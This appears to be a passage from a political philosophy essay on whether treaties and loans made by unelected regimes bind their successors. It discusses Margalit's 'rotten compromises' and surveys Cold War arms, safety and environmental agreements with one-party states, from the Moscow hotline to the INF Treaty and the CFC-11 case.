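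Benefiting from an arrangement may not oblige anyone to keep it. Robert Nozick imagined neighbours who set up a public address system and took turns entertaining the street with music and stories. He denied that someone who had enjoyed the broadcasts without agreeing to the scheme owed the others a day's work when his turn came. Veldanians could likewise deny that they must keep treaties the council signed for them, even if they benefit. This seems right about many treaties, but a ban on dangerous tests differs from Nozick's example because people already have a duty not to expose their neighbours to serious danger. The treaty settles what that duty requires and allows each side to check on the other. Veldanians would therefore have a reason to comply even if the council's consent created no obligation for them.

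A successor government can also renegotiate. The Biological Weapons Convention lets a member withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. Loans have no such clause, and a new government with an empty treasury has little leverage over its creditors. So this reply is stronger for arms treaties than for debts.

All three replies are about what the state owes to outsiders. Pavel (2026) notes that state consent also greatly affects relations between a state and its citizens. None of the replies implies that a Veldanian wrongs anyone by campaigning against the council's treaties, or that the council may jail her for it.

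### Wiens on recognition with conditions

One possible solution is to recognise only rulers who pass a moral test, so that no one else could borrow, sell resources or sign treaties in a country's name. Wiens (2011) argues in *The Statist Implications of Cosmopolitan Commitments* that this might harm the people it was meant to protect.

His argument begins with a theory of why rulers ever govern well. They do so when they need the cooperation of some of their citizens, and those citizens can refuse it without making themselves worse off. A merchant who can hide her money from the tax collector, for instance, can ask for reliable courts in return for paying. The number of supporters a ruler needs also matters. A ruler who depends on twenty generals can give each of them a monopoly or a mine, but if he depends on a million people, it is cheaper to provide things that benefit everyone, such as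 roads and schools.

A ruler whose position depends on foreign recognition has to satisfy foreign governments and needs his citizens' support less. Wiens expects foreign governments to use this power for their own purposes. He notes that China, India and Russia refused to recognise Kosovo, which he attributes to their fear of encouraging groups at home that wanted independence. Even well-meaning outsiders would care less about the citizens' interests than the citizens do, and know less about them.

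Wiens opposes abolishing what Pogge calls the borrowing and resource privileges, but his own theory gives abolition some support. He accepts that a ruler with a reliable income from natural resources needs taxpayers less. Foreign loans seem to have a similar effect, at least until repayment is due. Cutting off both would make the ruler depend more on his citizens.

The danger Wiens describes comes from letting outsiders judge rulers, and a narrower test might reduce it. If loans bound a country only when a freely elected parliament had approved them, the ruler could satisfy lenders only by satisfying voters. Somebody would still have to decide whether the parliament was freely elected, and Wiens would expect governments to judge their allies leniently. He supports his claim about recognition with examples rather than a systematic test, so it is hard to say how large the effect is.

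### A loan, a mine and a test ban

The implications of these arguments depend on the agreement. Suppose the chairman of Veldania's council signs three agreements in one year, and an elected government replaces the council six years later.

An unelected ruler borrows $500 million from a foreign bank at 8 per cent, repayable in equal instalments over twenty years, and spends it on a villa and a larger personal guard. He sells a foreign company the right to mine copper for thirty years at a royalty of 2 per cent, although similar mines elsewhere pay 8 per cent, and takes a private payment for doing so. He also joins neighbouring countries in banning tests of a new weapon whose fallout drifts across borders. The ban includes inspections, and any member may leave on a year's notice.

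| Agreement | Who benefits | Who pays | What the elected government may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan | The chairman, his guard and the bank | Taxpayers, at about $51 million a year | Refuse to repay, if the bank knew where the money was going |
| Mining concession | The company and the chairman, and to some extent the miners | The public, which loses most of the royalties it should have had | Cancel the concession or demand a fair royalty, and pay for useful investment |
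| Test ban | People in Veldania and the neighbouring countries | The armed forces, which give up a possible weapon | Leave by giving notice, but not test in secret or treat the ban as void |

The loan is the easiest case. When the chairman falls from power, Veldania has made six years of payments and still owes about $420 million for things its people never used. The bank cannot claim that it relied on him in good faith if it knew about the villa. If he had shown it convincing plans for a hospital, either an innocent lender or an innocent public would have to bear the loss, and under Sack's doctrine the public would bear it.

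The concession is a harder case because the mine also does some good. If the company sells $1 billion of copper a year, the low royalty costs Veldania $60 million annually, and a company that got those terms through bribery has no right to keep them. But it may also have built a smelter and a railway, and the new government should not take these without paying for them.

In 2012, for example, Egyptian state companies cancelled a contract, made under President Hosni Mubarak, to supply gas for Israel at prices many Egyptians thought corruptly low. The companies said they cancelled because of unpaid bills. Arbitrators awarded Israel's electricity company about $1.8 billion in 2015, and it settled for $500 million in 2019.

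By agreeing to the test ban, the chairman gave up very little that belonged to Veldanians, since they had no right to drop fallout on their neighbours. He may have given up a weapon they will one day need for their defence, but the notice clause allows for that. The ban also brought him no money.

These results depend on what the agreements contain. A loan that paid for vaccines would bind the new government. If the neighbours had obtained the test ban by promising to send back Veldanian dissidents who fled to them, the new government could reject that promise and keep the rest of the agreement.

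### Soviet treaties after 1991

Russia faced a choice like this in December 1991, when the Soviet Union, a one-party state for most of its history, broke up. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, had won a competitive election that June. Soviet leaders whom voters could not remove had signed the 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, the Biological Weapons Convention and the 1987 treaty that eliminated a class of missiles. In January 1992 Russia's foreign ministry told the embassies in Moscow that Russia would carry out the treaties the Soviet Union had made. Neither Russia's government nor the United States claimed that the treaties had lapsed because the Communist Party had no mandate.

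The strategic arms treaty START is a weaker example than it looks, because Russia was bound partly by its own consent. Mikhail Gorbachev signed the treaty in July 1991, but it was not yet in force when the Soviet Union ended, and Russia's parliament approved it in November 1992. The 1990 treaty limiting tanks and other conventional weapons in Europe shows more clearly how a successor can renegotiate. Russia objected to the limits it had inherited on forces near its northern and southern borders, and in 1996 the other members agreed to relax them.

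Yeltsin's government also had selfish reasons to take over these obligations. It wanted the Soviet Union's permanent seat on the UN Security Council and its status as a recognised nuclear power, and it could hardly claim those while disowning Soviet promises. The episode is good evidence that such treaties can survive the fall of the ruling party that signed them, but weaker evidence that anyone felt morally bound to keep them.

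Russia also did not draw the distinction between treaties and loans that the Veldanian example suggests it might have. It took on the Soviet Union's foreign debt in exchange for Soviet property abroad, regardless of what the loans had paid for, and finished repaying it in 2017. The Bolsheviks, by contrast, had cancelled the tsar's foreign loans in 1918.

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania refused to inherit any Soviet treaties. They objected to Soviet rule as a foreign occupation that began when Stalin annexed their countries in 1940, so their refusal is closer to the case of former colonies than to Tesón's argument about unrepresentative governments. Yet by the end of January 1992, all three had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as states without nuclear weapons, although the Soviet Union had helped write it.

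## When an agreement with an oppressive regime is itself wrong

A government can be bound by an agreement that it was wrong to make. Russia took over the Soviet Union's arms treaties in 1992, for example, but that does not settle whether Western democracies should have signed them with Soviet rulers.

### Rawls on states outside the Society of Peoples

Rawls treated relations with outlaw states as part of nonideal theory. He held that the long-run aim of liberal and decent peoples is to bring every society to honour the law of peoples. They may create a forum, inside or outside the United Nations, to expose cruel institutions to public view. Because he doubted that criticism alone would work, he also allowed them to deny an outlaw state economic help or refuse to admit it as a member in good standing of arrangements that benefit everyone. He thought this choice depended on the likely consequences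 and that philosophy had little to add.

This leaves more room for treaties than the word "outlaw" suggests, because if exclusion is a matter of political judgement, including an outlaw state cannot always be wrong. But a footnote in the same chapter supports a stricter view. Rawls imagined a developed society like the Aztecs, which leaves law-abiding peoples alone but enslaves its lower class and sacrifices some of them in its temples. He wrote that it cannot take part in a system of social cooperation unless it honours human rights. The two passages are consistent if a narrow treaty, such as one to prevent collisions at sea, is a *modus vivendi* and not cooperation in his sense, but he did not say this.

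Rawls gave well-ordered peoples six principles for fighting outlaw states but none for signing treaties with them. In discussing the Second World War, he asked whether Britain could justifiably bomb German cities while it stood alone, and suggested that the emergency may have ended once Russia showed it could keep fighting. But he did not ask whether Britain was right to ally itself with Stalin.

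Benevolent absolutisms are an easier case, because Rawls gave them a right of self-defence. He added that the right to go to war normally includes helping one's allies, but he did not say who may be an ally. If a benevolent absolutism may fight off an invader, it is hard to see why it would be wrong for a liberal neighbour to promise to help.

### Margalit's rotten compromises

The philosopher Avishai Margalit wrote about the agreements Rawls passed over. *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises* (Margalit 2009) calls a compromise rotten if it establishes or maintains an inhuman regime, meaning one that combines cruelty with humiliation. His earlier Stanford lectures, *I. Indecent Compromise II. Decent Peace* (Margalit 2006), define cruelty as a pattern of wilfully causing pain and distress, and humiliation as treating human beings as if they were not human. Both must be systematic and permanent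 features of the political order, so a few brutal police stations would not make a regime inhuman.

Margalit forbids only rotten compromises, which he rejects even for the sake of peace. Otherwise, he thinks people may have to give up even justified claims to territory for a lasting peace. John Gray's review in The New York Review of Books quotes the opening of the book, where Margalit says it pursues "just a peace" and not "a just peace".

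Margalit's reason for the ban is that morality concerns what people owe one another simply as human beings. A regime that treats some people as less than human attacks the assumption on which all other moral claims depend, including the claim that peace is worth having. This explains why such regimes are especially evil, but not why one may never make a deal that preserves one, since refusing might leave more people under inhuman treatment. In the lectures, Margalit admitted that "come what may" was an overstatement, and allowed a rotten compromise if it prevents much worse cruelty and humiliation. When he presented the book in 2009, he stated the ban without this exception. The earlier version is more plausible, because a rule meant to protect people from inhuman treatment should not require us to allow more of it.

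Margalit's longest example is the United States Constitution. To win the southern states' support, its framers allowed the import of slaves until 1808 and required free states to return slaves who escaped. Some of the framers may have believed that the union would eventually end slavery. Margalit replies that the end must be in sight within a generation, because nobody may impose a lifetime of oppression on some people so that later people can live better. In the lectures he thought the twenty-year import clause pushed this test to its limit. By 2009 his view was firmer, and he called the recognition of slavery "a cockroach in the soup".

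### Munich

On 29 September 1938 the leaders of Britain and France met Hitler and Mussolini in Munich. They agreed that Czechoslovakia would give Germany the Sudetenland, a border region where most people spoke German. Hitler promised to make no more territorial demands in Europe, but six months later his army occupied Prague.

Margalit concludes that the Munich agreement was rotten because Hitler signed it. Hitler was trying to destroy the idea of a shared humanity, and the other signatories should have seen this by 1938. Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, sincerely wanted peace, and Margalit does not think that his motive, his misjudgement of Hitler or the agreement's content made it rotten. He imagines Walther Rathenau, a respected foreign minister of Germany's earlier democracy, asking for the same territory so that the Sudeten Germans could determine their own future. That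 request might have been mistaken, but it would have rested on a moral argument. Krista Thomason explains in *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises*, a review in The Key Reporter, that on this view Munich would have been rotten even if Hitler had kept his word.

This fits awkwardly with a definition based on what an agreement does. It also separates the signatory too sharply from the content. The people of a Sudeten town would have become citizens of a democracy under Rathenau, whereas under Hitler the town's Jews and Social Democrats came within reach of the Gestapo, which arrested thousands of opponents in the region. Philosophy Now's *Margalit and Limits to Political Compromise* gives another reason, that the agreement strengthened the Nazi regime, and this fits the definition better.

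Munich therefore gives little support to a ban on every agreement with a regime like Hitler's. When war broke out in September 1939, Britain and Germany exchanged assurances that they would observe the 1925 ban on using poison gas in war. Those assurances did not hand anyone over to the Gestapo, and it is hard to believe that Britain should have refused to exchange them because the other side was Nazi Germany.

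The Munich agreement harmed the Czechoslovaks, who had no part in making it. Their representatives came to the city, but the four powers did not let them present their case. When an audience member raised this in 2009, Margalit agreed that most rotten compromises harm a third party.

### The forced repatriations after Yalta

At Yalta in February 1945, Britain and the United States each signed an agreement with the Soviet Union to return one another's liberated citizens. Western armies were finding huge numbers of Soviet prisoners of war and forced labourers in Germany, as well as Soviet men who had fought in German uniform. The Red Army was reaching camps that held British and American prisoners. The agreements did not mention force, but Stalin wanted everyone back, and Allied soldiers later beat people who refused to board the trains. The Western powers returned more than two million Soviet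 citizens in all, many of whom went willingly.

The reviewer for Commonweal, an American Catholic magazine, credits Margalit with showing that even the need to defeat Hitler could not justify this "craven agreement", and adds that most of the returned soldiers "met grisly ends". The claim about the soldiers seems too strong. Soviet figures published by the historian Viktor Zemskov suggest that about 15 per cent of returning prisoners of war went to the security police and another 22 per cent to labour battalions, while most of the others went home or back into the army. But the Allies sent people back against their will without knowing what would happen to each of them.

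Lord Selborne, a minister in Churchill's government, objected in 1944 to forcing these men back to the Soviet Union because many would be going to their deaths. Anthony Eden, the foreign secretary, wanted British prisoners home quickly and good relations with Stalin. According to David Runciman's review in The National, *Let's not make a deal*, Margalit considers the forced returns rotten and thinks Eden deceived himself about Stalin.

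The leaders at Yalta also accepted a Soviet-backed government in Poland, after Stalin promised free elections that he never allowed. No Polish government took part in the talks, so this agreement too harmed people who had no say in it. But the Red Army already held Poland, and the Western powers could not have removed it without another war. The people they sent back, however, were in Western camps, so the Western powers could have stopped the returns. In December 1945 the United States did limit forced returns, mainly to deserters, collaborators and men captured in German uniform.

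### What counts as maintaining a regime

Margalit's definition depends heavily on the word "maintain". The Commonweal reviewer points out that, by Margalit's own account, signing a treaty with a regime gives it some legitimacy. If that legitimacy helps to maintain the regime, the rule forbids every agreement with an inhuman regime. But Margalit thinks the Allies were right to side with Stalin, whose regime he also considers inhuman. The reviewer suggests that the real rule may be to avoid agreements with inhuman regimes unless the agreements help to fight worse regimes.

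The alliance gave Stalin legitimacy, but it also gave him more substantial help, including hundreds of thousands of American trucks. According to a review in Commonweal, Margalit defends the alliance by distinguishing Nazism, which excluded some people from moral concern altogether, from Stalinism, which was cruel but did not reject shared humanity in principle. The reviewer doubts that this distinction is enough to support the defense, and questions whether killing an innocent person for being a Jew is so much worse than killing one for standing in the way of a revolution.

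The alliance can be justified without this distinction. Hitler was conquering and murdering on a vast scale, and the Red Army was doing most of the fighting against him, so the alliance falls under the exception in Margalit's lectures whichever ideology was worse. The reviewer also worries that the war was too unusual to yield general rules. Few governments today face a choice like that of 1941, but many could persuade themselves that they do. The exception should therefore require evidence that the greater cruelty is likely and that the agreement will help to prevent it.

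Philosophers also disagree about whether a democracy that is right to make a painful agreement still does wrong by making it. The theologian Nigel Biggar, in *Compromise*, thinks that a morally right compromise calls for regret about what was lost but leaves no guilt. Others think a government can do the right thing and still wrong someone. *Political compromise and dirty hands* (2022) calls such bargains "dirty", meaning that politicians ought to make them despite the wrong, and distinguishes them from "rotten" ones, which some people think nobody should ever make. On the second view, a democracy that makes a dirty bargain may owe the victims something, such as asylum or an honest admission of what it did.

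### Who does the harm and who bears it

These examples support a distinction between making an agreement with an oppressor and agreeing to take part in the oppression. Britain's poison gas assurances were of the first kind. The repatriation agreements were of the second, because Allied soldiers could carry them out only by forcing terrified people onto trains. The clause on escaped slaves was also of the second kind, because it committed Massachusetts, which had no slaves of its own, to returning people who had escaped from slavery elsewhere. In such cases a democracy shares responsibility with the oppressor, since its own officials help carry out the oppression.

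As Margalit notes, the peremptory norms of international law already void treaties based on genocide, torture or slavery, so there may be no obligation to keep an agreement that itself oppresses people.

Agreements also differ in who bears the burden. Two governments that each scrap a hundred missiles give up something of their own, whereas Britain and France gave up part of Czechoslovakia at Munich. Rulers of a dictatorship can also shift the burden onto subjects who had no say, so it matters who bears it within the state as well as which state bears it. A ruler who accepts a limit on his missiles bears most of the burden himself, but if he promises to export grain during a famine, his subjects bear it.

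An agreement that burdens people who had no say in it is not always wrong. How much the burden matters depends on how severe it is and whether those people had a right to be spared it. For example, closing a nerve gas factory puts its workers out of a job, perhaps without anyone consulting them, but nobody has a right to go on making nerve gas. An agreement that leads to people being sent to labour camps is different, because everyone has a right not to be sent to one.

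### An arms treaty that also pays

A harder case is an arms treaty that is not cruel in itself but brings an oppressive government money and prestige. Suppose Veldania's jails have grown into camps where guards starve and beat members of the banned church, so the regime is clearly inhuman in Margalit's sense. Its council has a stock of nerve gas. A neighbouring democracy offers $400 million if the council destroys the gas within five years under inspection, and the democracy's president will sign the treaty in Veldania's capital.

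Nothing in this treaty requires anyone to harm the prisoners. That would change if the council used them to drain the gas shells, or if the democracy promised to stop talking about the camps. Such a promise would harm the prisoners by silencing one of the few governments willing to speak about them, even though it might look like ordinary diplomatic courtesy.

The effect of the money depends on how the democracy pays it. Suppose $250 million goes directly to foreign contractors to destroy the gas. If the council would never have spent its own money on this, the payment doesn't free up money for other uses. The remaining $150 million goes to the Veldanian treasury. If the camps cost $50 million a year, that would fund them for three years. Giving medicine instead would not solve the problem if the council had planned to buy the medicine anyway, because it could then spend that money on the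 camps.

Prestige is harder to measure. Margalit says a full compromise recognises the other side's point of view as legitimate, but the democracy can accept that Veldania has real security concerns without accepting that it has a right to starve people. A signing ceremony in Veldania's capital blurs this difference, because state television can present it as approval of the council. If ministers signed in a third country and their government went on criticising the camps, the council would gain less prestige and the inspectors could still do their work. The pluralist argument for dealing with every kind of regime supports signing the treaty but does not require a state visit.

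In 2009 an audience member asked Margalit about nuclear deals with Iran and North Korea, and he admitted that he had not dealt with the question well enough. He thought a deal with an inhuman regime might be right if its weapons were a threat, but said not to make one otherwise. Ruling out all other deals goes further than his own definition. For example, if Veldania's gas threatened nobody and the council offered to destroy it for nothing and without a ceremony, refusing would not help any prisoners.

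Paying only for the destruction of the gas therefore seems permissible, though other oppressive governments may learn that a stock of nerve gas attracts attention. If the council insists on the extra $150 million, the democracy should refuse unless it has good evidence that the council is likely to use the gas and that no cheaper offer would succeed. Without that evidence, it would help fund the camps in order to remove a weapon that might never have killed anyone.

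## What arms and safety agreements with one-party states achieved

The argument for paying Veldania to destroy its nerve gas depended on Veldania doing so. Democracies have some relevant experience, because they made many agreements on weapons and safety with the Soviet Union, several of which also bind China. The first required little more than a working telegraph line. By the end of the 1980s, Soviet soldiers were blowing up their own missiles while American officers watched and counted.

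### Keeping in touch

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, some messages between President Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took many hours to arrive. That December the United States proposed a direct line between Washington and Moscow. The Soviet Union accepted in April 1963, and a teletype link opened on 30 August. Miller (2020), in *Nuclear Hotlines*, calls this the two countries' first bilateral arms control agreement.

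Nobody needed to check compliance with the hotline agreement, since either side would notice if the line went dead. But the hotline could also carry threats quickly. During the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, Washington and Moscow exchanged about twenty messages, in which President Johnson tried to convince the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that he too wanted a ceasefire. On 10 June Kosygin warned of a clash that would lead to "a grave catastrophe", and Johnson ordered the US Sixth Fleet towards the Syrian coast. Miller thinks the hotline made the crisis worse at that moment, though it is hard to know whether a slower or vaguer warning would have been safer. The fighting soon stopped, and the two governments kept the line through every later quarrel, adding a satellite link in 1978, fax machines in 1986 and email in 2008.

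The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 set rules of conduct for Soviet and American naval officers, whose warships had been shadowing and sometimes bumping each other. Ships must avoid collisions and stay out of each other's formations, and ships on surveillance must keep a safe distance. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the United States proposed talks in March 1968 and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970. Naval staffs then wrote the agreement in two nine-day sessions. Smith's *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* attributes this speed to keeping the talks practical and away from political attention.

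The US-Soviet Incidents at Sea agreement (IncSea) has no inspectors, but crews can see violations for themselves. Each navy can protest through the other's attaché, and the two sides review the year's incidents at an annual meeting. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler 2022) describes how this arrangement survived the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. In April 1980, while the USS *Harlan County* was watching a Soviet exercise in the Barents Sea, the United States counted six Soviet violations in eight days. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the annual review in Moscow. A Pentagon lawyer objected that the review was the place to complain about violations, so the American delegation went but declined the more lavish entertainment. The Soviet officers were hurt and repeatedly pointed out that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

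In 1983 John Lehman, President Reagan's navy secretary, said the US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea had "worked very well". Lehman was a hawk with no obvious reason to flatter Moscow, so his opinion carries some weight. When the Americans raised a pattern of harassment at an annual meeting, it stopped, and they changed how their aircraft approached Soviet bombers. According to the European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union*, twelve NATO members, including the United States, eventually made such agreements with the Soviet Union. The agreements have not ended the danger. In *Naval Incident Management in Europe, East Asia and South East Asia*, Anthony, Su and Saalman (2023) cite evidence that the number of incidents has been growing, and note that coastguards, some of them heavily armed, have had no part in the navies' discussions.

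### Reporting nuclear accidents

The third agreement of this kind followed the Soviet government's delay in reporting a nuclear accident. A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. The government announced the accident only on the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. In May the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, proposed an international system of prompt warning. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) brought government experts to Vienna that summer to draft a convention, and its members adopted it on 26 September.

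According to the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, a state must report the time, place and nature of an accident if radioactive material has crossed, or may cross, a border in amounts that could matter for another state's safety. It can warn the affected states directly or through the IAEA. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)* lists 136 parties, including a few international organisations. Parties may also report accidents with nuclear weapons, but do not have to.

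The weakness of the duty to report is that the government with the most to hide is the first to judge whether an accident is serious enough. Moscow did show early signs of change. When a Soviet submarine carrying nuclear missiles caught fire off Bermuda in October 1986, Gorbachev informed Reagan within about a day, while it was still afloat. The US Navy would probably have found out anyway. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe picked up radioactive ruthenium, which scientists traced to the southern Urals, where Russia reprocesses nuclear fuel. Russia denied being the source, and no state reported an accident. The amounts that reached other countries were harmless, so Russia may have had no duty to report one. As with Chernobyl in 1986, other countries learned about the release from their own instruments.

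### Limits on tests and on the spread of weapons

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 was the first to require both superpowers to stop a nuclear weapons activity they were already carrying out. In August 1962 the United States and Britain had proposed a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater. Khrushchev accepted that scope in July 1963, and negotiators from the three countries finished the text in Moscow within two weeks. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections. The United States had wanted seven a year, and the Soviet Union had offered three.

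The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty has no verification system. It hardly needed one, because satellites can detect the flash of a nuclear explosion in the open air and aircraft can collect its debris. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain never tested in the atmosphere again. Debris from some Soviet and American underground tests did drift across borders, which the treaty forbids. The treaty reduced fallout much more than it slowed the arms race, since both superpowers carried out more tests after 1963 than before, nearly all of them underground. China, a one-party state, and France, a democracy, refused to sign and tested in the atmosphere until 1980 and 1974 respectively.

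The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 (NPT) is the clearest case of a one-party state helping to write rules for other countries. The United States and the Soviet Union drafted it as joint chairmen of an eighteen-nation disarmament committee in Geneva. Selezneva (2025), in *Negotiations on Articles I & II of NPT*, explains that its first two articles, which forbid the transfer and receipt of nuclear weapons, grew out of policies each superpower had already adopted. By about 1960 both policies were weakening. Moscow had promised to help China acquire a bomb, and Washington was considering ways to share control of nuclear weapons with its allies, including a NATO fleet with multinational crews. *The Long Shadow of the Past* (2024), an article on West Germany's nuclear status, notes that this fleet would have given West Germany a limited say over Western nuclear forces. Soviet leaders were determined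 to prevent that, and agreement became possible once the Americans gave up the plan.

In August 1967 the American and Soviet chairmen presented identical drafts, with the article on inspections left blank. The U.S. Department of State's *Telegram From the Mission in Geneva to the Department of State* records that Alexei Roshchin, the Soviet chairman, wanted to agree on that article quickly so that the two could more easily defend the treaty at the UN General Assembly. Other countries had less influence, though they did win changes, including a stronger commitment to disarmament. In a United Nations transcript from March 1968, the American delegate goes through proposals that the chairmen had left out of their revised draft, beginning with Nigeria's.

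The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) lets the five states that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 keep them, but requires them to negotiate towards disarmament in good faith. All other members give up nuclear weapons and accept IAEA inspections to verify that they have done so. The drafters exempted themselves from the strictest rules they wrote. The NPT resembles the old standard of civilisation in this way, although one of the drafters was a communist state.

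The results of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty have been fairly good. The National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008) reports that in the mid-1960s American intelligence thought as many as fifteen countries had incentives to build nuclear weapons. Only five have done so since: Israel, India, Pakistan, North Korea and South Africa, which later gave them up. The treaty's contribution is debatable, as the Archive says, because American alliances also gave countries such as West Germany and Japan less reason to want a bomb. But of the five, only North Korea had joined the treaty before it built weapons. Inspectors also failed to discover a secret weapons programme in Iraq, another member, until after its defeat in the Gulf War of 1991.

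### The INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy weapons they already had. It covered all ground-launched missiles, nuclear and conventional, with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The central idea came from the American side in 1981, when Reagan offered not to deploy new intermediate-range missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped its own. Moscow refused, and its negotiators walked out in 1983 when the American missiles began to arrive. In 1987 Gorbachev agreed to eliminate the whole class, and he and Reagan signed the treaty that December.

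The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty let the United States and the Soviet Union check on each other much more closely than earlier treaties had. The two governments exchanged detailed lists of their missiles and where they kept them. Inspectors then visited the sites to check the lists, watched the missiles being destroyed, and could return at short notice. Americans also lived outside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia to monitor what left its gates, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. In the first three years, according to the Federation of American Scientists, the American inspection agency sent 129 teams to watch Soviet eliminations and provided 64 teams to escort Soviet inspectors. A joint commission settled disputes over procedure and met 26 times in 13 years, according to the U.S. Department of State.

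The Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* reports that the Soviet Union eliminated 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, for a total of 2,692. The one-party state therefore gave up more than twice as many missiles as the democracy. It did so in front of witnesses, and eliminated its last launchers in May 1991, a few days before the deadline.

In January 1988 Senator Jesse Helms of North Carolina claimed that the Soviet Union had declared too few of its SS-20 missiles and that "they intend to cheat on a massive scale" (Los Angeles Times, 1988). No hidden stock of SS-20s came to light. But in 1990 the Americans learned that before signing the INF Treaty Moscow had supplied SS-23 missiles, a different type, to East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria without mentioning it in the negotiations, and Washington accused it of bad faith.

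The right to carry out inspections under the INF Treaty ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. American intelligence officials say Russia began testing a banned cruise missile in the late 2000s. The United States first made the accusation publicly in July 2014, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*. Russia denied it and complained that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire banned missiles. The United States withdrew on 2 August 2019, citing the Russian missile, though American officials also disliked being bound by limits that China had never accepted. Russia then declared a moratorium on deploying missiles the treaty had banned, but abandoned it in August 2025.

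Russia's government after 1991 was not a one-party state, since rival parties could compete for power, however unfairly. On the American account, then, the one-party Soviet Union largely kept the treaty and multi-party Russia broke it. This doesn't mean that one-party states are more trustworthy, because the Soviet Union was under inspection and the inspections had ended by the time of Russia's tests.

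### The Biological Weapons Convention

Soviet conduct was far worse where nobody could inspect. In 1969 Britain proposed a treaty to ban biological weapons, under which the UN Secretary-General would investigate complaints that a country had used them. The United States and the Soviet Union left that procedure out of the identical drafts they presented in August 1971. Under the final text, a member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Western governments accepted this partly because they thought biological weapons had little military use. President Nixon had renounced them in 1969.

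The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and within two years had greatly expanded its research on biological weapons. Much of the work took place under Biopreparat, an agency that appeared to make medicines and vaccines. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (Leitenberg and Zilinskas, 2012) describes a secret enterprise that employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. Many of those involved believed that the Americans were secretly doing the same, and an inspection system might have shown them that they were wrong.

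In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB seized hospital records. The United States voiced its suspicions in 1980 but could not prove them, and some Western scientists found the meat story plausible. One of them, the biologist Matthew Meselson, was able to investigate in the city after the Soviet Union collapsed. In 1994 he and his colleagues published a map showing that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant on the day of the leak.

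The programme's exposure began in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain. British and American leaders confronted Gorbachev privately, but it was Boris Yeltsin who admitted the programme in 1992 and ordered it to stop. That September Russia agreed to exchange visits with Britain and the United States. The visits stopped within a few years, and no foreign inspector ever entered the Russian military laboratories. The United States still accuses Russia of keeping an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

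Multi-party states have also taken advantage of weak treaties or rejected inspections. South Africa, whose white minority chose its governments in contested elections, joined the convention in 1975 and ran a secret chemical and biological weapons programme in the 1980s, though a much smaller one. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement to add inspections to the convention, arguing that they would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of its drug companies and biodefence laboratories.

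### The ozone layer and the missing CFC-11

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 has no inspectors either, but it has done much better. Its members agreed to cut, and later end, production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and insulating foam that destroy the ozone layer. Governments negotiated it through the UN Environment Programme, and the United States and the Nordic countries were among those pressing for deep cuts. The Soviet Union obtained a clause letting countries finish factories already in their national plans. China joined in 1991, after the members had agreed to set up a fund to help developing countries pay for substitutes. With the fund's help, China officially stopped producing CFCs for ordinary uses in 2007.

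Members report their own production and consumption, so a country that lies, or doesn't know what its factories are doing, can appear to comply. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka, an American government scientist, and his colleagues reported that the atmospheric concentration of one of these chemicals, CFC-11, was falling only about half as fast as before 2012. They calculated that someone was releasing about 13,000 extra tonnes a year, probably in eastern Asia. That summer the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that foam manufacturers in several Chinese provinces had told its investigators they used CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives.

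A year later Matthew Rigby and colleagues narrowed down the source, using instruments on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma. When the wind blew from China, the air contained more CFC-11. They combined these readings with weather models and found that eastern China released about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–17 than in 2008–12, mostly in or near the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase. There were too few stations elsewhere to locate the rest.

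Chinese officials at first doubted that the illegal production they had found could explain so much, but they raided plants, destroyed equipment and prosecuted some offenders. Two studies published in 2021 found that emissions from eastern China had returned to their earlier level by 2019, and that global emissions had fallen sharply too.

The Soviet anthrax programme was government policy, whereas the CFC-11 came from firms breaking Chinese law. China had little reason to protect them once the evidence was public, and some reason to care about its reputation in a treaty that had paid for its factories to convert. The case suggests that a one-party state can correct a breach quickly when it wants to. It gives less reason for confidence in detection inside China, since foreign scientists raised the alarm after the emissions had been rising for about five years.

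### Who objected to one-party authors

Few of these treaties' many critics objected that a one-party state had helped to write them, and some of the fiercest critics were one-party states themselves. China denounced the test ban as a fraud meant to preserve the superpowers' monopoly. When the General Assembly endorsed the NPT in June 1968, the four votes against it came from Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia, and the first three were one-party states. A declassified history of the negotiations, released by the U.S. Department of State (2018), has a chapter on "problem countries" that includes Australia, Italy and Japan as well as communist Romania and Yugoslavia.

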